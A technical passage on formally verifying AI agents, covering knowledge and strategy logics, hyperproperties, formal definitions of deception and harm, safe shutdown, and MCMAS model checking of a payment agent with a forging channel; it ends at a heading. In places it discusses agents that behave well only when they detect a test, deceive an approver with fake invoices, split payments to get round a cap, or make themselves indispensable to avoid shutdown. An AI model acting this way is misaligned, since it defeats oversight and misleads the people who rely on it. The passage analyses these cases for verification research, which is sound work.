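*Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) uses a formal logic to distinguish knowing that a working strategy exists (*de dicto*) from knowing of a particular strategy that it works (*de re*). Only *de re* knowledge guarantees that the agent can carry the strategy out. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) makes a matching distinction between two kinds of ability. An agent has objective ability if some strategy works from the actual state, and subjective ability if a single strategy works from every state the agent considers possible.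 A requirement about shutdown should use subjective ability, although both kinds take a lot of computation to check.

Even an operator who has subjective ability may not use it. For example, an operator with a working off switch may leave a harmful agent running because the agent's reports look fine.

### Acting alike whether or not anyone is watching

Test results are only useful if the agent behaves the same way outside the test. No single run can show that it does, because the claim is about how the agent would have acted in a different setting. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of all its runs. One of their main examples, from computer security, is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with high clearance not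 affect what users with low clearance observe.

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended linear temporal logic so that a formula can name several runs and compare them. One of their security formulas requires any two runs with the same initial public inputs to have the same public outputs. Adapted to an agent under observation, it becomes:

*for all runs π and π′: always (inputs of π = inputs of π′) → always (actions in π = actions in π′)*

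Here "inputs" covers everything the agent receives except signs that somebody is watching.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs with identical inputs can differ by chance, and the agent then violates the formula even if being watched doesn't affect its behavior. One remedy is to count the random numbers as part of the input. Another is a weaker formula, which requires only that every unwatched run have *some* watched run with the same actions. But an agent that makes unapproved payments in one watched run in a million and in half of all unwatched runs can satisfy this formula, because the same actions are possible in both cases. Clarkson and colleagues leave probabilities to future work.

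The weaker formula may also stop holding when engineers turn a design into a program. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A program that always outputs the secret stays within the permitted behaviour but leaks it. This kind of refinement only removes possible runs, so any trace property that held for the design still holds for the program. The stricter formula for the watched agent also still holds, because removing runs can't create a mismatched pair.

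Getting evidence for a property is harder than writing a formula for it, because any run that a tester examines is a watched run. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a related result: when an agent's behaviour can depend on signs of being tested, passing a finite set of behavioural tests does not distinguish an aligned agent from one that complies only when it detects a test. Telling them apart would take information beyond inputs and outputs. To show that such agents can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply fully when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) identifies a similar limit in monitoring, where a single trace of a system whose workings are hidden generally cannot establish a property that relates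 several runs.

Knowledge similarly depends on other runs, and Finkbeiner lists it as a hyperproperty in *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2021). *HyperATL* (2022) combines comparisons between runs with strategic ability. This could express, for example, that an operator can inspect the agent without changing what the agent sees.

### Deception

Deception involves intentions and false beliefs, neither of which K can describe. Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors define it in structural causal games, which are diagrams of causes and effects with variables for chance events, agents' decisions and agents' utilities (numbers for how good an outcome is for each agent). As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

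1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief and intention are both defined through behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would become willing to switch to a different policy if that outcome were guaranteed either way.

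Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and either defends or retreats. Its opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gains 2 if the opponent doesn't attack and another 1 for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). In equilibrium it always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller therefore bluffs, earning 2 where an honest retreat would earn 1. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and earn 3, so it bluffs to prevent the attack, and all three conditions hold.

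The payment agent would deceive the approver in this sense if it described a fake invoice as genuine in order to get consent. To establish that, a verifier has to know what the agent would write if consent were certain and what the approver would do on learning that the invoice was fake. An approver who clicks "yes" on everything would not act differently on learning the truth, so by this definition the approver has no belief about the invoice and, oddly, the agent cannot deceive them about it.

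Sahbane and colleagues also built a program that checks whether the definition is met by going through every possible setting of a game. They used it as a shield during training, so the signaller adopted a better policy only if that policy passed the check. In the war game, the signaller learned the best honest policy both with the shield and with a rival method that cuts the causal link between the signaller's choice and the opponent's decision. In a second game, the signaller could gain only by influencing the other player's bet. It again learned the best honest policy with the shield, but it learned nothing with the rival method, which removes honest influence as well as deception. Both games have a single time-step and an opponent with a fixed policy, and the authors warn that exhaustive checking may become intractable in larger games.

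### Harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm without referring to the agent's intentions. Their definition needs a causal model of the situation, a utility for each outcome from the point of view of the person affected, and a default utility, which represents what that person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if:

- the utility of the outcome is below the default, and
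- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have led to something even worse.

Whether an action counts as harm can depend on the choice of default. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter if tipping is the default, as in the United States, but not where nobody expects a tip. Similarly, suppose the payment agent has always paid a supplier a week early and now pays on the due date. It has harmed the supplier if the default is early payment, but not if the default is the contract's terms.

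Whether harm is strict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. Its driver, Bob, is allowed ten seconds to react to an alert, so the car steers into a fence and injures him. The manufacturer's model contains only two options, hitting the fence and doing nothing. Doing nothing would have injured Bob more severely, so the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him. Bob claims he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. Adding the alert to the model as a third option makes the harm strict. A modeller can therefore avoid a finding of strict harm by leaving out an action the agent could have taken.

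In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson define harm by comparing an action with a default action instead of a default utility. They object that the default-utility definition is too permissive, because causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. Beckers and colleagues reply with the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, this does not count as harm under the default-action definition, although the doctor clearly harmed the patient.

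In both definitions somebody has to choose a baseline, and no check of the agent can supply it.

### Safe shutdown

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, combine ability, knowledge and value in a definition of safe shutdown. In their model the agent acts, a human may then request shutdown, the agent decides how to respond, and the system either stops or continues. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

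- **Obedience.** If the human requests shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance.** The agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information the human has, continuing has a lower expected utility than stopping.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down has an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral level.

An obedient and cautious agent overseen by a vigilant human provably has non-negative expected utility for that human. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and an obedient agent complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The agent therefore does at least as well as one that always stops, and caution guarantees that always stopping has an expected utility of at least zero.

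The proof is simple, but its conditions are hard to check. Vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt point out that anyone who had this function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for an off switch. Obedience doesn't depend on values, but it needs a definition of shutdown. If the payment agent stops after scheduling forty transfers for the next morning, the company has to decide whether those transfers count as part of the agent.

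The definition also permits some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would have no reason to stop it as long as the overall result was good. The definition doesn't require the agent to be useful either, since an agent that always shuts down immediately meets all three conditions if stopping is harmless. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, exclude such an agent by also requiring it to pursue its objectives effectively when nobody is shutting it down.

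One might hope that an agent with the same goals as its user would obey anyway. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that this can fail when each side knows something the other doesn't. In their example, an agent has code that deletes files for a user. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the agent knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and both sides receive the same payoff if the code runs:

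| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks first, the user's best reply is to allow the code only on version 2, for an average payoff of 1. If the agent runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, the average is 1.75, the best possible. An agent that fully shares the user's goals would therefore sometimes run code without asking. A company that wants its agent always to ask has to make that a separate norm and accept that it will sometimes lower the payoff.

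### Goals that only have proxies

Nobody has a formula for "act in the user's interest". What designers can write down are proxies, meaning measurable quantities that usually go along with the goal. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose this for norms such as fairness and social acceptability, which resist exact logical specification. Each norm gets a score φᵢ, which is negative when the agent violates the norm, and a weight αᵢ. The total deviation is

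Ψ = Σ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ)

and a filter adjusts the agent's actions to reduce it. Suppose an action scores −2 on privacy and +5 on speed, with both weights equal to 1. Then Ψ is 2, so the speed doesn't cancel out the privacy violation. In the authors' simpler "conscience score", which adds up the weighted scores directly, it would, and the action would score +3.

The mathematics is exact, but it applies only after someone has defined fairness as a number. A proof that the filter reduces the fairness score Ψ (lower is fairer) shows that the agent has become fairer only to the extent that Ψ measures fairness.

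### Bounding harm without a theory of value

Since nobody can specify everything that matters, verifiers have to settle for partial specifications. The case for them is that many serious harms can be limited without a complete account of what is good. A company doesn't need to define a good payment in order to require

*always (total paid today ≤ £5,000)*

This bound is an ordinary trace property, and it limits the loss whether the agent is malicious, confused or working from a forged message. Several proposals to make AI safe by proof rely on bounds of this kind. A bound can also be deliberately too strict. Carey and Everitt note that a human who always requests shutdown counts as vigilant, and a company can likewise block some legitimate payments to keep its rule simple.

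The case against is that an agent good at pursuing goals may satisfy the letter of a norm while defeating its purpose. Santos-Grueiro cites a broad literature on how optimising for a measurable quantity can separate it from the goal it was meant to track. If the rule caps each payment at £500, the agent can split a £2,000 invoice into four payments. Carey and Everitt found a similar loophole in shutdown. An agent could obey every shutdown request and keep the human vigilant, yet never receive a request because it has made itself so indispensable that stopping it would be a disaster. They added a caution requirement to close this loophole, but they could do so only because they had noticed it.

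How much a partial specification achieves depends on what it restricts. Stolen money has to leave the account, so a cap on total daily payments limits theft however the agent splits or describes them, provided the cap covers every way of sending money. Requiring an approver's consent is less reliable, because consent is only a sign that a payment is proper and the agent can get it by misleading the approver. Designers should therefore try to limit something the harm requires. This is much harder for some harms than for theft. For instance, an agent can give subtly bad advice without taking any step that it wouldn't also take to give good advice.

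| Property | Kind of formula | What the verifier must observe or assume | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment without approval | Temporal logic over one run | Every payment route, and the approver's actual consent | Established model checkers and runtime monitors |
| The operator knows of any danger | Temporal logic with K | Which states look the same to the operator | Model checkers such as MCMAS |
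| The operator can switch the agent off | Strategic logic, with one strategy for all states the operator considers possible | Everything that the agent and the operator can do | Research tools such as MCMAS-SLK |
| The agent acts alike whether or not anyone is watching | Hyperproperty | Watched and unwatched runs with the same inputs, or the agent's inner workings | Research prototypes for small models |
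| The agent does not deceive | Conditions on a structural causal game | How the agent and its target would act in other circumstances | Exhaustive check for toy games |
| The agent does no harm | Causal model with utilities | The affected person's utilities, a default, and all the alternatives | Enumeration of cases in small models |
| Safe shutdown | Probabilities and expected utilities in a causal model | The human's true utility function, and a definition of shutdown | An algorithm that needs the same information |
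| The agent acts in the user's interest | None, only proxies | How well each proxy tracks the goal | Optimisers and filters for the proxies |

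## Checking knowledge and correct behaviour with a model checker

An agent's knowledge depends on which states are reachable, so a program that finds all the reachable states can also determine what the agent knows. MCMAS, an open-source model checker for multiagent systems, does this. *Automatic verification of multi-agent systems by model checking* (Raimondi and Lomuscio, 2005) explains the MCMAS algorithm and reports tests of it on two communication protocols. MCMAS can also check what an agent knows on the assumption that some other part of the system works correctly. This matters for the payment agent, which cannot inspect the messaging service it relies on.

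### Green states and red states

Lomuscio and Sergot divide each agent's local states in an interpreted system into allowed "green" states and faulty "red" ones. They divide the states of the environment, which for the payment agent is the messaging channel, in the same way. They call the result a deontic interpreted system. A red state can represent a crash, a protocol breach or the failure of any other property the modeller cares about.

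Such a system gives a meaning to three operators, where i and j are agents:

- **K_i φ** ("i knows φ"): φ is true in every reachable global state in which i has the same local state as now.
- **O_i φ**: φ is true in every reachable global state in which i is green.
- **K̂_i^j φ** ("K-hat"): φ is true in every reachable global state in which i has the same local state as now and j is green.

The operator O satisfies the axioms of standard deontic logic, but Lomuscio and Sergot warn against reading O_i φ as "it is obligatory for i that φ". If the approver works in London in every state of the model, then O_channel (the approver works in London) is true, although the channel has no such duty.

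The definition of O_i φ also doesn't refer to the present state. The green states are the same whichever state the system is in, so O_i φ is true either in every state of the model or in none. That makes O unsuitable for duties that come into force after a violation, such as the payment agent's duty to report an unapproved payment. A verifier has to write those duties as temporal formulas.

K̂_i^j φ means the same as K_i (j is green → φ). Unlike K_i φ, it can be true when φ is false, because j may be in a red state. The 2005 version of MCMAS had a symbol for K̂, but the formula language in Imperial College London's user manual, *MCMAS v1.2.2*, does not. Current users therefore need to write the longer form, using a built-in proposition for each agent that is true when the agent is green.

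Because colours belong to local states, a modeller can't always use them to express the norm that matters. The payment agent's local state doesn't include whether the approver has consented, so "paid without consent" can't be one of its red states, though "paid without receiving a message" can. The modeller can get round this by adding an auditor, an extra agent that records consents and payments and enters a red state if a payment comes before consent. In MCMAS an agent's local state can change in response to other agents' actions, so the auditor takes only a few lines to write.

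### The payment agent in eight states

Four yes/no variables are enough to model the payment agent with a single invoice. The variable *approved* belongs to the approver, *received* and *paid* to the agent, and *forged* to the channel. All four start as "no", and the following can happen:

- The approver may consent at any time and can't withdraw consent.
- Once the approver has consented, the channel may deliver the message or lose it.
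- The agent pays only after it has received a message.
- In the harder version, the channel may deliver a forged message while the agent is still waiting. This sets *forged* to "yes" for good, and the channel counts as red from then on.

Four variables have 16 combinations. With an honest channel, only states 1 to 4 in the table below are reachable. With a channel that may forge, all eight are. (MCMAS lets all agents act at once in each step, which adds transitions but no further states.)

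| State | Approved | Received | Paid | Forged | K approved, honest channel | K approved, forging channel | K-hat approved, forging channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | no | yes | – | no | yes |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | yes | – | no | yes |
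| 7 | no | yes | yes | yes | – | no | yes |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | no | yes |

With the honest channel, the agent has paid only in state 4. The approver has consented there, and no other reachable state looks the same to the agent. So the model satisfies both

*always (paid → approved)*

and

*always (paid → K_agent approved)*.

With the forging channel, both formulas fail. The counterexample to the first is the run 1 → 5 → 7, in which the channel delivers a forged "yes" and the agent pays before the approver has decided. If the approver then consents, the system moves to state 8, where *paid → approved* is true again. Checking only final states could therefore miss the violation.

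The second formula fails even on the run 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, where the approver consents, the genuine message arrives and the agent pays. The agent can't distinguish state 4 from state 7, in which the approver hasn't consented. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015) explain in *MCMAS* that the tool's counterexample to a claim of knowledge includes such an indistinguishable state. The approver has consented in five of the eight states, but the agent doesn't know it in any of them.

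K-hat gives a different result. The formula

*always (paid → K̂_agent^channel approved)*

holds, because the channel is green only in states 1 to 4, and among those the agent has paid only in state 4. But the formula is also true in state 7, where the company has just paid a fraudster. It shows that the agent's conclusion would be right if the channel were honest. That helps to locate the fault, but it doesn't protect the money.

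This result also depends on *forged* staying "yes". If the modeller reset it once the forged message had arrived, the channel would be green again when the agent paid, and K-hat would fail too. Raimondi and Lomuscio avoid this in their examples by letting a red state record that a fault happened earlier.

The channel's description in the tool's input language, ISPL, could look like this:

```
Agent Channel
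  Vars:
    forged : boolean;
  end Vars
  RedStates:
    forged = true;
  end RedStates
  Actions = {lose, deliver, forge};
  Protocol:
    Other : {lose, deliver, forge};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    forged = true if Action = forge;
  end Evolution
end Agent
```

The protocol allows all three actions in every state. Deleting *forge* from the actions and the protocol, along with the line that refers to it under "Evolution", gives the honest channel.

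### How the checker computes a verdict

MCMAS computes the set of reachable states where each part of a formula is true, starting with the innermost parts. The set for "not φ" contains all the reachable states outside the set for φ, and the set for "φ and ψ" is the overlap of the sets for φ and ψ.

To check *always (paid → approved)* with the forging channel, the algorithm looks for states from which a violation is reachable:

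1. *Paid → approved* is false only in state 7.
2. State 5 leads to state 7, so the algorithm adds it.
3. State 1 leads to state 5, so the algorithm adds that as well.
4. No other state leads to any of these three, so the search stops.

The formula is therefore true in the other five states. But the system starts in state 1, so the verdict is "false".

For K_agent approved, the algorithm first finds the states without approval, which are 1, 5 and 7. It then adds every state that looks to the agent like one of these. The agent has only three local states (waiting, received but not paid, and paid), and states 1, 5 and 7 cover all three, so the algorithm adds all the remaining states. The agent therefore knows it has approval in none of the eight states. For K-hat, the algorithm starts with only the unapproved states in which the channel is green, which leaves just state 1. Only state 2 looks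 the same to the agent as state 1, so K-hat is true in every state except these two.

Listing states one by one works for eight of them but not for 10²⁰, so MCMAS represents a set of states by a Boolean formula that is true of exactly those states. For the forging channel, the reachable states are those that satisfy

(¬received ∧ ¬paid ∧ ¬forged) ∨ (received ∧ (approved ∨ forged)).

MCMAS stores such formulas as ordered binary decision diagrams. Each diagram is a flowchart of yes/no questions, always asked in the same order, that ends in "true" or "false". It merges identical parts of the flowchart and leaves out questions whose answers make no difference. A full tree for four variables has 15 questions. The diagram for the formula above needs five if the order is *received*, *approved*, *forged*, *paid*, and seven if the order is *paid*, *forged*, *approved*, *received*.

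The algorithm combines sets by operating directly on their diagrams, so it never has to list the states. Its speed depends heavily on the order of the variables. Lomuscio and colleagues tried four initial orders on a puzzle about a horse race. With 40 horses, the run with one order took 224 seconds, and the run with another hadn't finished after 24 hours.

### The bit transmission problem

Raimondi and Lomuscio's first test has a similar structure to the payment agent. A sender sends a bit to a receiver over a channel that can lose messages but not alter them. The sender keeps sending the bit until it gets an acknowledgement, and the receiver starts sending acknowledgements once it has the bit. The test checks whether, whenever the sender has received an acknowledgement, it knows that the receiver knows the bit.

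They checked this with two kinds of faulty receiver:

| Fault | K: the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit | K-hat: the same, assuming the receiver works correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver may fail to acknowledge the bit | True | True |
| The receiver may acknowledge a bit it never received | False | True |

Each check took about 0.05 seconds. A receiver that stays silent delays the sender but doesn't mislead it, since any acknowledgement that arrives is genuine. A receiver that sends false acknowledgements has the same effect as the forging channel, because the sender can no longer tell a true message from a false one.

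Lomuscio and Sergot also consider adding a controller that blocks false acknowledgements. The sender then knows that the receiver has the bit, on the assumption that the controller works correctly. For the payment agent, software that checks a digital signature on each "yes" could do the same. But the company would then rely on the signature software and on the approver's signing key staying secret, so a verifier would have to model failures of both.

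Even without faulty agents, a lossy channel limits what the sender and receiver can know together. A group has common knowledge of a fact if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Lomuscio and colleagues show that the sender and receiver don't have common knowledge of the bit even after an acknowledgement has arrived. The payment agent doesn't need common knowledge, because its rule requires only that the agent know of the consent. If the rule required the approver to know that the agent had received the consent, the agent would have to send back an acknowledgement.

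### The dining cryptographers

The second test comes from a puzzle by David Chaum. Three cryptographers have finished dinner, and the bill has been paid anonymously by one of them or by their employer, the US National Security Agency. They want to find out whether the agency paid, without exposing a colleague who did. Each flips a coin that only they and the neighbour on their right can see, so everyone sees two coins. Each then announces whether those two coins match, but a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite.

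If nobody reverses an announcement, the number of "different" announcements is even, because going round the table and back to the start involves an even number of changes between heads and tails. A single reversal makes the number odd, so an odd number shows that one of them paid, but not who.

MCMAS confirmed that after an odd number of differences, a cryptographer who didn't pay knows that one of the other two did, but not which. It also confirmed that after an even number, it is common knowledge that none of them paid. Raimondi and Lomuscio then let the first cryptographer break the protocol by announcing the opposite of the truth. The second cryptographer can no longer draw the usual conclusion from an odd number, but can still draw it under K-hat, which assumes that the other two follow the protocol.

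The 2005 version took 1.2 seconds for three cryptographers, 18.8 for five, 649 for seven and 9,644 for eight. Nearly all of this time went into building the model. With eight cryptographers, checking a formula took only about one second. Raimondi and Lomuscio attribute the increase in time from seven to eight cryptographers to the decision-diagram software, which failed to find a compact variable order in reasonable time. Memory use rose from 7.5 to 230 megabytes on a computer that had only 256.

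Eight cryptographers have only 2,304 possible starting positions, from nine possible payers and 256 ways for eight coins to fall, so the number of cases was not the problem. Raimondi and Lomuscio put the size of this model at about 10³⁶, but they calculated that figure by counting all combinations of local states and actions, most of which never occur, and squaring the result.

Later figures are much better. Lomuscio and colleagues tested version 1.2.2 in 2015 against two other checkers, MCK and MCTK. They asked whether a first cryptographer who hadn't paid would learn whether a colleague had, without learning who:

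| Cryptographers | MCMAS 1.2.2 | MCK | MCTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 s | 75 s | 0.13 s |
| 20 | 0.67 s | 47,937 s | 35 s |
| 50 | 13.4 s | More than 24 hours | 72 s |
| 60 | 14.2 s | More than 24 hours | More than 24 hours |

With 60 cryptographers there are about 7 × 10¹⁹ starting positions, far too many to list. The developers of MCMAS made the comparison themselves, although they adapted the models so that each checker worked with the same number of variables. The improvement since 2005 is not all due to the algorithm, because the later test used a faster computer and a different encoding of the puzzle.

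For a formula without knowledge operators, version 1.2.2 of the model checker checked a model with 250 cryptographers in 3,040 seconds. It took 1,916 seconds for 150 cryptographers but only 841 for 200, so run times are hard to predict from the size of the problem. Imperial College London now lists version 1.3.0 as the latest public release.

Puzzles like this one are very regular, which suits decision diagrams. Lomuscio and colleagues describe a software procurement contract that may be a better guide to real rules. It includes penalties for parties that deviate from it, and its model has about a million reachable states. MCMAS showed that a client who keeps to the contract always knows that, unless the installation is correct, some third party will face a penalty. Checks of this kind took a few seconds. The payment agent with one invoice is much smaller, and even a model with a dozen invoices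 and several approvers might well be manageable. Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* offers MCMAS-P, an experimental version of MCMAS for systems with an unbounded number of agents.

### Settings that change the verdict

The algorithm is exact, but its result also depends on how MCMAS interprets the input file, so a careless modeller can get "true" for the wrong reason.

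A model checker can miss a violation if the declared range of a variable is too narrow. Suppose the company wants to check that the agent never pays out more than £5,000 a day, and the modeller declares the daily total as a number from 0 to 5,000. According to Lomuscio and colleagues, MCMAS forces any value above the upper limit back into the declared range. The total in the model then can't exceed £5,000, so the formula is true whatever the agent pays. MCMAS can search for such overflows, but the user has to switch that option on.

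The result can also depend on how ISPL handles a step in which several variables could change. By default, only one of an agent's update rules takes effect in each step. Under the alternative convention, rules for different variables take effect together. In a short example from the user manual, a state has three possible successors under the default but only one under the alternative, and the example's formula is true only under the default.

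Modellers also need to choose fairness conditions carefully. In the bit transmission problem, the sender eventually learns that the receiver knows the bit only if the modeller requires the channel to work infinitely often. The safety property about acknowledgements holds with or without this requirement. If a fairness condition is so strong that no run satisfies it, every formula about "all fair runs" is vacuously true.

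MCMAS's default settings matter most when checking the off switch. MCMAS can check whether an operator has a strategy for stopping the agent, but by default it assumes that the operator can see the whole state of the system. It would therefore report that the operator can stop the agent even if the operator doesn't know which of two servers the agent is running on. A verifier who wants to know whether the operator can actually stop the agent should use the "uniform" option, which requires the operator to take the same action in all states that look the same to them.

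### Other checkers for knowledge and strategy

MCMAS normally bases knowledge on the current local state alone, so an agent forgets anything that state doesn't record. MCK, from the University of New South Wales, offers alternatives. The *MCK 1.1.0 User Manual* (2014) lists three versions of knowledge, based on what the agent observes now, on that observation plus a clock, or on everything the agent has observed. The choice can change what the payment agent knows. A "yes" that arrives after a single step must be a forgery, because a genuine one takes at least two steps, one for the approver to consent and one for the channel to deliver the message. An agent with a clock therefore knows that this message is forged, but the agent in the eight-state model doesn't. However, checking knowledge with perfect recall takes a lot of computation, and according to Lomuscio and colleagues, MCK supports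 it for only one agent.

SMCDEL, a program by Malvin Gattinger, checks formulas of dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how knowledge changes after events such as public announcements. Its input is a list of yes/no facts, a law that says which combinations of facts are possible, and a list of the facts each agent can observe. For the payment agent, the law is the formula for the reachable states given above, and the agent observes *received* and *paid*. With this input, SMCDEL would give the same answers about K as MCMAS. But the user has to work out the law, whereas MCMAS computes the reachable states from the agents' behaviour.

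VITAMIN is a model checker for strategic logics. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses it with NatATL, a logic for stating that a group of agents can reach a goal by following a short list of "if this, do that" rules. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the permitted length, so a language model, Qwen3-32B, proposes a list and VITAMIN checks it. This pipeline reached 92% accuracy on the paper's benchmark and handled systems with up to 50 states and groups of up to 11 agents.

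The division of labour is sensible because a bad proposal from the language model can't pass the check. A "no" answer is weaker evidence, since the language model may have missed a strategy that exists. Another limitation is that the rules in Aruta and colleagues' strategies may refer to any fact in the model. For the payment agent, "if approved, pay; otherwise wait" would therefore count as a winning strategy, even though the agent can't see whether the approver has consented.

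| Tool | Logic | Input | Output | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMAS | Branching-time temporal logic with K, O, group knowledge and strategies | A program that describes each agent's states, actions and protocol | True or false, counterexamples, example runs and some strategies | Latest public release 1.3.0, plus experimental versions for unbounded and open systems |
| MCK | Temporal logic with three versions of knowledge, and some probability | A description of the system in MCK's own language | A verdict on each formula | First released in 2003; manual for version 1.1.0 dated August 2014 |
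| SMCDEL | Dynamic epistemic logic, with announcements | Facts, a law, and what each agent observes | Whether a formula is always true, or the states where it is true | Open-source Haskell program |
| VITAMIN | Strategic logics, including NatATL | A game with its states, actions and transitions written out | Whether a group has a winning strategy | In research use in 2026 |

For the approval rule, MCMAS is the most convenient of the four because it computes the reachable states itself and can express both the agent's knowledge and the assumption that the channel is honest. MCK is better if the agent keeps a log whose time stamps matter.

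## Checking normative systems, agent programs and reward-driven agents

MCMAS can check a claim while assuming that one component, such as the channel, works correctly. A company whose money passes through several components also wants to know which of them have to work. To find out, researchers on normative systems check the model repeatedly, each time assuming that a different group of agents obeys the rules.

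### Norms as forbidden transitions

*Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, by Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, defines a normative system as a set of forbidden transitions. Each transition in the model belongs to the agent that causes it. Every state must keep at least one permitted transition, so that obeying the norms never halts the system. If all agents comply, the system behaves as if the forbidden transitions did not exist.

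Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, in *On the Logic of Normative Systems*, turn this into a temporal logic. Write η for a normative system, and call a run compliant if it contains no transition that η forbids. Then:

- **O_η φ** ("φ is obligatory under η"): φ holds on every compliant run.
- **P_η φ** ("φ is permitted under η"): φ holds on at least one compliant run.

There is always some compliant run, so whatever is obligatory is also permitted. As with the operator O in MCMAS, "obligatory" here covers everything that compliance guarantees, including facts that do not appear in any norm.

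### Which agents have to comply

Suppose the payment agent's bank also checks transfers, and three agents have one norm each:

- The payment agent must not request a transfer before a "yes" has arrived.
- The channel must not deliver a "yes" that the approver didn't send.
- The bank must not carry out a transfer without the approver's consent, which it confirms with the approver directly.

The approver has no norms to break here. The objective is *always (money sent → approved)*, and there are eight possible patterns of compliance:

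| Who complies | Objective | A run that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Fails | The agent requests a transfer unprompted, and the bank carries it out |
| Payment agent | Fails | The channel forges a "yes", the agent requests a transfer, and the bank carries it out |
| Channel | Fails | The agent requests a transfer without a "yes", and the bank carries it out |
| Bank | Holds | – |
| Payment agent and channel | Holds | – |
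| Payment agent and bank | Holds | – |
| Channel and bank | Holds | – |
| All three | Holds | – |

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge call a group *sufficient* if the objective holds whenever at least that group complies. The smallest sufficient group here is the bank alone, but the payment agent and the channel together are also sufficient. A group is *necessary* if the objective holds only when the whole group complies. No agent is necessary here, because the objective still holds if any one of them breaks its norms. The *resilience* of a normative system is the largest number *k* such that any *k* agents can break their norms without defeating the objective. Here it is 1, because money can leave without consent if the bank and either of the others break their norms.

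For an objective about all runs, such as this one, a single check is enough to decide whether a group is sufficient. The verifier lets everyone outside the group misbehave, and any further compliance only removes runs. Objectives about what is *possible* are harder to check, because further compliance can remove the runs that make them true. Suppose the company wants to be able to pay an emergency bill while nobody can reach the approver. If only the channel complies, the payment agent can still request the transfer and the bank can carry it out. If the payment agent also complies, the company can no longer pay the bill. A verifier therefore has to consider larger groups too. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that deciding sufficiency is co-NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time.

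Their Norm Compliance CTL can express such results as formulas. It adds an operator [P] to branching-time logic. P describes a group of agents, and [P] φ means that φ holds whenever the agents that comply form such a group. The operator suits safety arguments engineers already make, for example that a plant won't overheat as long as one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. For the payment example, P would be "the bank, or both the payment agent and the channel".

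### An error in a published example

In *NORMC*, Kaźmierczak, Pedersen and Ågotnes describe a prototype model checker for this logic, written in 228 lines of Haskell. They tried it on an example from the paper that introduced the logic. Four researchers at a conference, a to d, share one printer, two scanners and three computers, which they take turns to pick up or put down. Researcher a needs the printer and a computer, b the printer and a scanner, c a scanner and a computer, and d only a scanner. A basic set of norms, which all four obey, includes a ban on taking equipment they don't need. Under a further norm, anyone holding all the equipment they need must put it all down on their next turn. The objective is that each researcher always eventually has everything they need at once.

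The original paper stated that the objective holds if a, b and c obey the further norm. NORMC checked the model, which has 62,500 states and 470,596 transitions, and found that the objective does not hold. The tool's counterexample is a loop in which all four researchers comply and a, b and c never get what they need. Researcher b, for instance, puts down the printer and picks up a scanner in the same move, and later swaps back, which the norms don't forbid.

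Kaźmierczak and colleagues repaired the example with a rule against putting anything down before one has everything one needs. With that rule, a, b and c are the only minimal group whose compliance is sufficient. The original paper had also named a, b and d as a sufficient group. Three specialists had published the faulty norm in a journal article, so a company shouldn't expect to find such gaps by reading its own rulebook.

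### Severity and unknown agents

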